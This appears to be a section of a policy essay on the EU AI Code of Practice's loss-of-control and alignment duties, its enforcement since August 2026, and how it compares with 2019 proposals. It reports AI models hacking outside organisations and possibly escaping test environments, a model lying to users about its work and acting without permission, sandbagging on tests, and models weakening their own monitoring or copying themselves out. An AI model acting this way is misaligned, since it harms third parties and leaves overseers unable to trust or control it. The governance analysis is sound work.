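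Misalignment counts as a possible source of risk, and the provider has to show that the resulting risk is acceptable. Having a misaligned model does not by itself break the provider's commitments. The chapter also covers only risks large enough to affect the EU market as a whole. If the clinic had built its appointment software on a frontier model, the model's provider would have been looking for dangers much larger than patients being unable to get an appointment.

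### The steps before a release

The provider first identifies the risks, which must include loss of control, and has to write scenarios of how loss of control might happen. For example, a model that writes much of a company's code might weaken the software that monitors the model.

The provider then analyses each risk, partly by testing the model. The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour they weren't looking for. Testers also have to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on purpose because it detects a test. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The experts consider 20 working days enough time for most tests. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed or the provider can't find anyone qualified. The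 provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and can give the estimate as a rough category such as "moderate".

Next, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set itself. For loss of control, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add propensities to these tiers but does not have to. For example, if a provider draws the line at a model that can run a hacking operation for a week without help, and its new model can sustain one for only an hour, the provider can argue that the risk is acceptable without showing anything about the model's goals. That argument is reasonable while models remain below the line, but it weakens as they become more capable.

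If the risk is not acceptable, the provider has to reduce it and go through the steps again before proceeding. It might filter the training data, monitor what the model does, or give only a few users access at first. The Code of Practice also counts AI models among the "insider threats" to a company, along with disgruntled employees, and asks providers to run models in closed environments so that the models can't copy themselves out.

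Finally, the provider reports to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. In the report, the provider must justify the release and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must include the results of relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. It must also include a "model specification", which describes how the provider intends the model to behave, for example which principles it should follow and what it should refuse.

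### What drafters could have written in 2019

The chapter has ten commitments. Most are process duties, and two of them include review duties as well.

| Commitment | What the provider has to do | Type of duty | Possible in 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Describe how it manages risk and reassess this every 12 months | Process and review | Yes |
| 2. Identification | Write scenarios for loss of control and other risks | Process | Yes |
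| 3. Analysis | Test what the model can do and tends to do; monitor it after release | Process | Partly; tests for language models came later |
| 4. Acceptance | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Outcome, by the provider's own criteria | In form, but without today's capability tiers |
| 5. Safety measures | Reduce risks to an acceptable level | Outcome, by the same criteria | Partly; several techniques came later |
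| 6. Security | Protect the model from theft and from copying itself out | Process | Mostly; models were not yet plausible insiders |
| 7. Model report | Justify the release, specify intended behaviour, update at set times | Process and review | Partly; a specification needs a model that follows instructions |
| 8. Responsibility | Say who is in charge of risk and give them resources | Process | Yes |
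| 9. Incidents | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Process | Yes, for most kinds of incident |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records and publish summaries where needed | Process | Yes |

None of these commitments has the form of the model outcome duty, under which a system's goals should match people's intentions. The outcome in commitments 4 and 5 is acceptable risk, which is easier to argue about but still depends on the criteria each provider sets, so a cautious company will hold itself to a stricter standard than a reckless one. Each provider must at least defend its criteria to the AI Office in writing.

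The review duties set the dates and triggers that the expert group's call for "regular assessments" lacked, and they required no new science. Under the chapter, a provider must update its report when the model's tendencies change materially, when people start using it differently, or after a serious incident or near miss. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. IEEE had suggested triggers for special reviews in its 2016 draft, so the expert group could have adopted the idea.

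To keep tests separate from training, the Code also bars providers from training a model on outside evaluators' test material without permission. The experts also mention that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. Christiano and colleagues had already kept one measure out of training in 2017.

Model specifications are the clearest example of something that could not have been required in 2018–2019. GPT-2 had no single intended result, and it could not reliably follow a written principle. Later models can follow instructions, so a provider can specify how it wants them to behave in any task, such as being honest about what they have done. A general-purpose model can then be aligned with that specification, even though it has no intended purpose in the sense of EU product law.

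However, the Code of Practice does not explicitly require providers to check the model's behaviour against its specification. It calls for tests of propensities, lists misalignment with human intent as one, and calls for testers to have the specification where relevant. A conscientious company would put these together, but the reader again has to infer the central step of the model process duty, which is comparing what a system does with what it is for.

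The chapter is also written for large companies with specialised staff. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs write that they drafted it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They worried that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models. A clinic could not have carried out such a programme, and neither could most of the companies that tried out the expert group's assessment list in 2019. A 2019 text would have had to be much shorter, perhaps little longer than the two questions the expert group could have added to its list.

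The chairs also complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for watching the frontier of AI development and considering its implications for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit and a review of the chapter about every two years. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November 2026 the AI Office presented a survey of technological developments, including incidents and the automation of AI research, to the Act's advisory forum. This survey comes close to the assessments that the expert group had asked for seven years earlier. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns are connected, chairs the Act's scientific panel.

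### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although the French and German governments had argued in 2023 that the risks lay in applications rather than models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

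Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either.

A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a company can show compliance by other appropriate methods. Signatories get more legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), but following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

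### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It has since been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office had few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The chairs had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

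Their first hard case had already come up in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

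If Benifei was right, incident reporting failed in the first case that mattered. OpenAI had signed the code, which commits signatories to report a serious cyberattack involving their model within five days of learning about it. The company may have thought the commitment didn't cover a test, or it may have told officials privately. Either way, the AI Office could not yet have fined it.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to get their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU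 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October the AI Office was investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) focuses on a question the case had raised, whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test environment. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The doubt probably comes from the product safety model again, since EU product law usually applies to things on the market, and a model still in testing may not count as on the market yet. The code's signatories promise to manage risk throughout development, including before a model reaches the market, so the two companies may have promised more than the law requires.

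The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies as of 6 December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could begin that month. The AI Office has shown that it can question companies, but nobody yet knows whether it can make one change a model because of how the model behaves.

### A release that alignment tests stopped

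The best evidence that alignment tests can be useful is OpenAI's own decision in September 2026 to cancel the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the model in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, 2026). Jain said it was more capable than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

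OpenAI did not need a theory of machine goals to find this out. It compared two versions of a system on behaviour it cared about, as the hypothetical video service did with its old and new recommenders, though OpenAI's tests were more elaborate and the stakes were far higher. The drop in satisfaction at the video service did not reveal the new recommender's "real" goal, but it was a good enough reason to hesitate.

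OpenAI chose the tests and the passing mark, and there is no sign that the AI Office was involved, so the code should not get credit for this decision. The company also had other reasons to be careful, since the summer had been full of news about AI systems going rogue and customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. Still, the case shows that alignment results can be definite enough to stop a valuable product, so a duty to obtain such results and act on them would not be meaningless.

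The July break-ins are evidence for the other side. Both companies had signed the code and employed safety specialists, but their precautions did not prevent models from attacking outside organisations. We also do not know how many models have passed alignment tests they should have failed.

### Why the assurance remains weak

A test can find misalignment much more easily than it can rule it out. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, the usual statistical estimate is that its true failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million tasks. Even this estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. A recommender in 2019 could not have recognised a satisfaction survey, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in real use, which is why the experts' warning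 about sandbagging matters.

Anthropic has gone furthest in publicly arguing that its models are safe enough in this respect. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for possible duties under Anthropic's own safety policy, so it reflects that policy more than EU law.

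METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, has checked several such reports. Its reviewers worked from unredacted versions for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and for a later review covering Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

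That review concerned automated research, which Anthropic treats as a separate threat from misalignment in its Risk Report of August 2026, so the review is only indirect evidence about alignment. But it shows that a leading developer can judge a risk very low and still fail to convince an outside reviewer.

The code's capability tiers leave another gap. A provider can truthfully report that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and an outside expert can agree, without either of them knowing whether the model is aligned.

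### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that the expert group missed a chance to set alignment duties in 2019. Companies now test for misalignment with imperfect methods and sometimes act on the results, so duties evidently don't have to wait until the science is settled. The opposite reading is that a duty written in 2019 would have been empty, because even well-funded laboratories with outside reviewers cannot give firm assurance of alignment in 2026.

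The code's drafters come closest to holding the first view. Although Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge", they wrote the duties anyway, and they appeal to the precautionary principle where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. The chairs and vice-chairs, who include Bengio, Schaake and the governance researcher Markus Anderljung, call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. But they do not discuss 2019, and they had much more to work with than the expert group did.

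Nobody prominent seems to have made the second argument about the 2019 texts. METR's criticism gives it some support, though METR was judging one company's case on automated research, not the usefulness of alignment duties. METR could criticise that case only because Anthropic had written down its reasoning. Even when a process duty produces an unconvincing report, it gives critics reasoning to examine that the public did not have before.

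The second reading is strongest as an argument against requiring companies to ensure that a system has the right goals. If nobody can establish in 2026 that a frontier model has the right goals, then nobody could have established it for a neural network in 2019, and companies would have complied by simply claiming that their systems did. The reading is a weaker argument against requiring companies to look for a gap between a system's objective and its purpose, because OpenAI's tests found such a gap, even if tests like these can miss others.

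The frontier models of 2026 can also plan, use tools and perhaps recognise a test. The recommenders and booking systems of 2019 could do none of this, and their operators could have learned a great deal from one survey or a telephone log. Weak assurance for the hardest current systems is therefore poor evidence that a modest check would have failed on those simpler ones. The difference between the systems also limits the first reading, because OpenAI's success depended on staff, methods and instruction-following models that did not exist when the expert group was drafting.

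A better argument for the second reading is that nobody would have been in a position to challenge a company's answers. METR did not exist in 2019, the AI Office was years away, and the Guidelines were voluntary. A company asked about its system's objective could have given a vague purpose and a flattering second measure, then advertised the system as aligned. If customers had believed it, that would have been worse than saying nothing about alignment, though the expert group accepted the same risk with fairness and explainability.

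A better argument for the first reading is that organisations learn by doing. Anthropic wrote its first report as practice, and METR has since told it that part of a later one was not good enough. Companies that had begun in 2019 by writing down what their recommenders optimised would have had several years of practice before ChatGPT appeared. Some of that practice would not have carried over to language models, since a satisfaction survey can't show whether a model is hiding something. But comparing each new version with the last and keeping one measure out of training would have carried over well.
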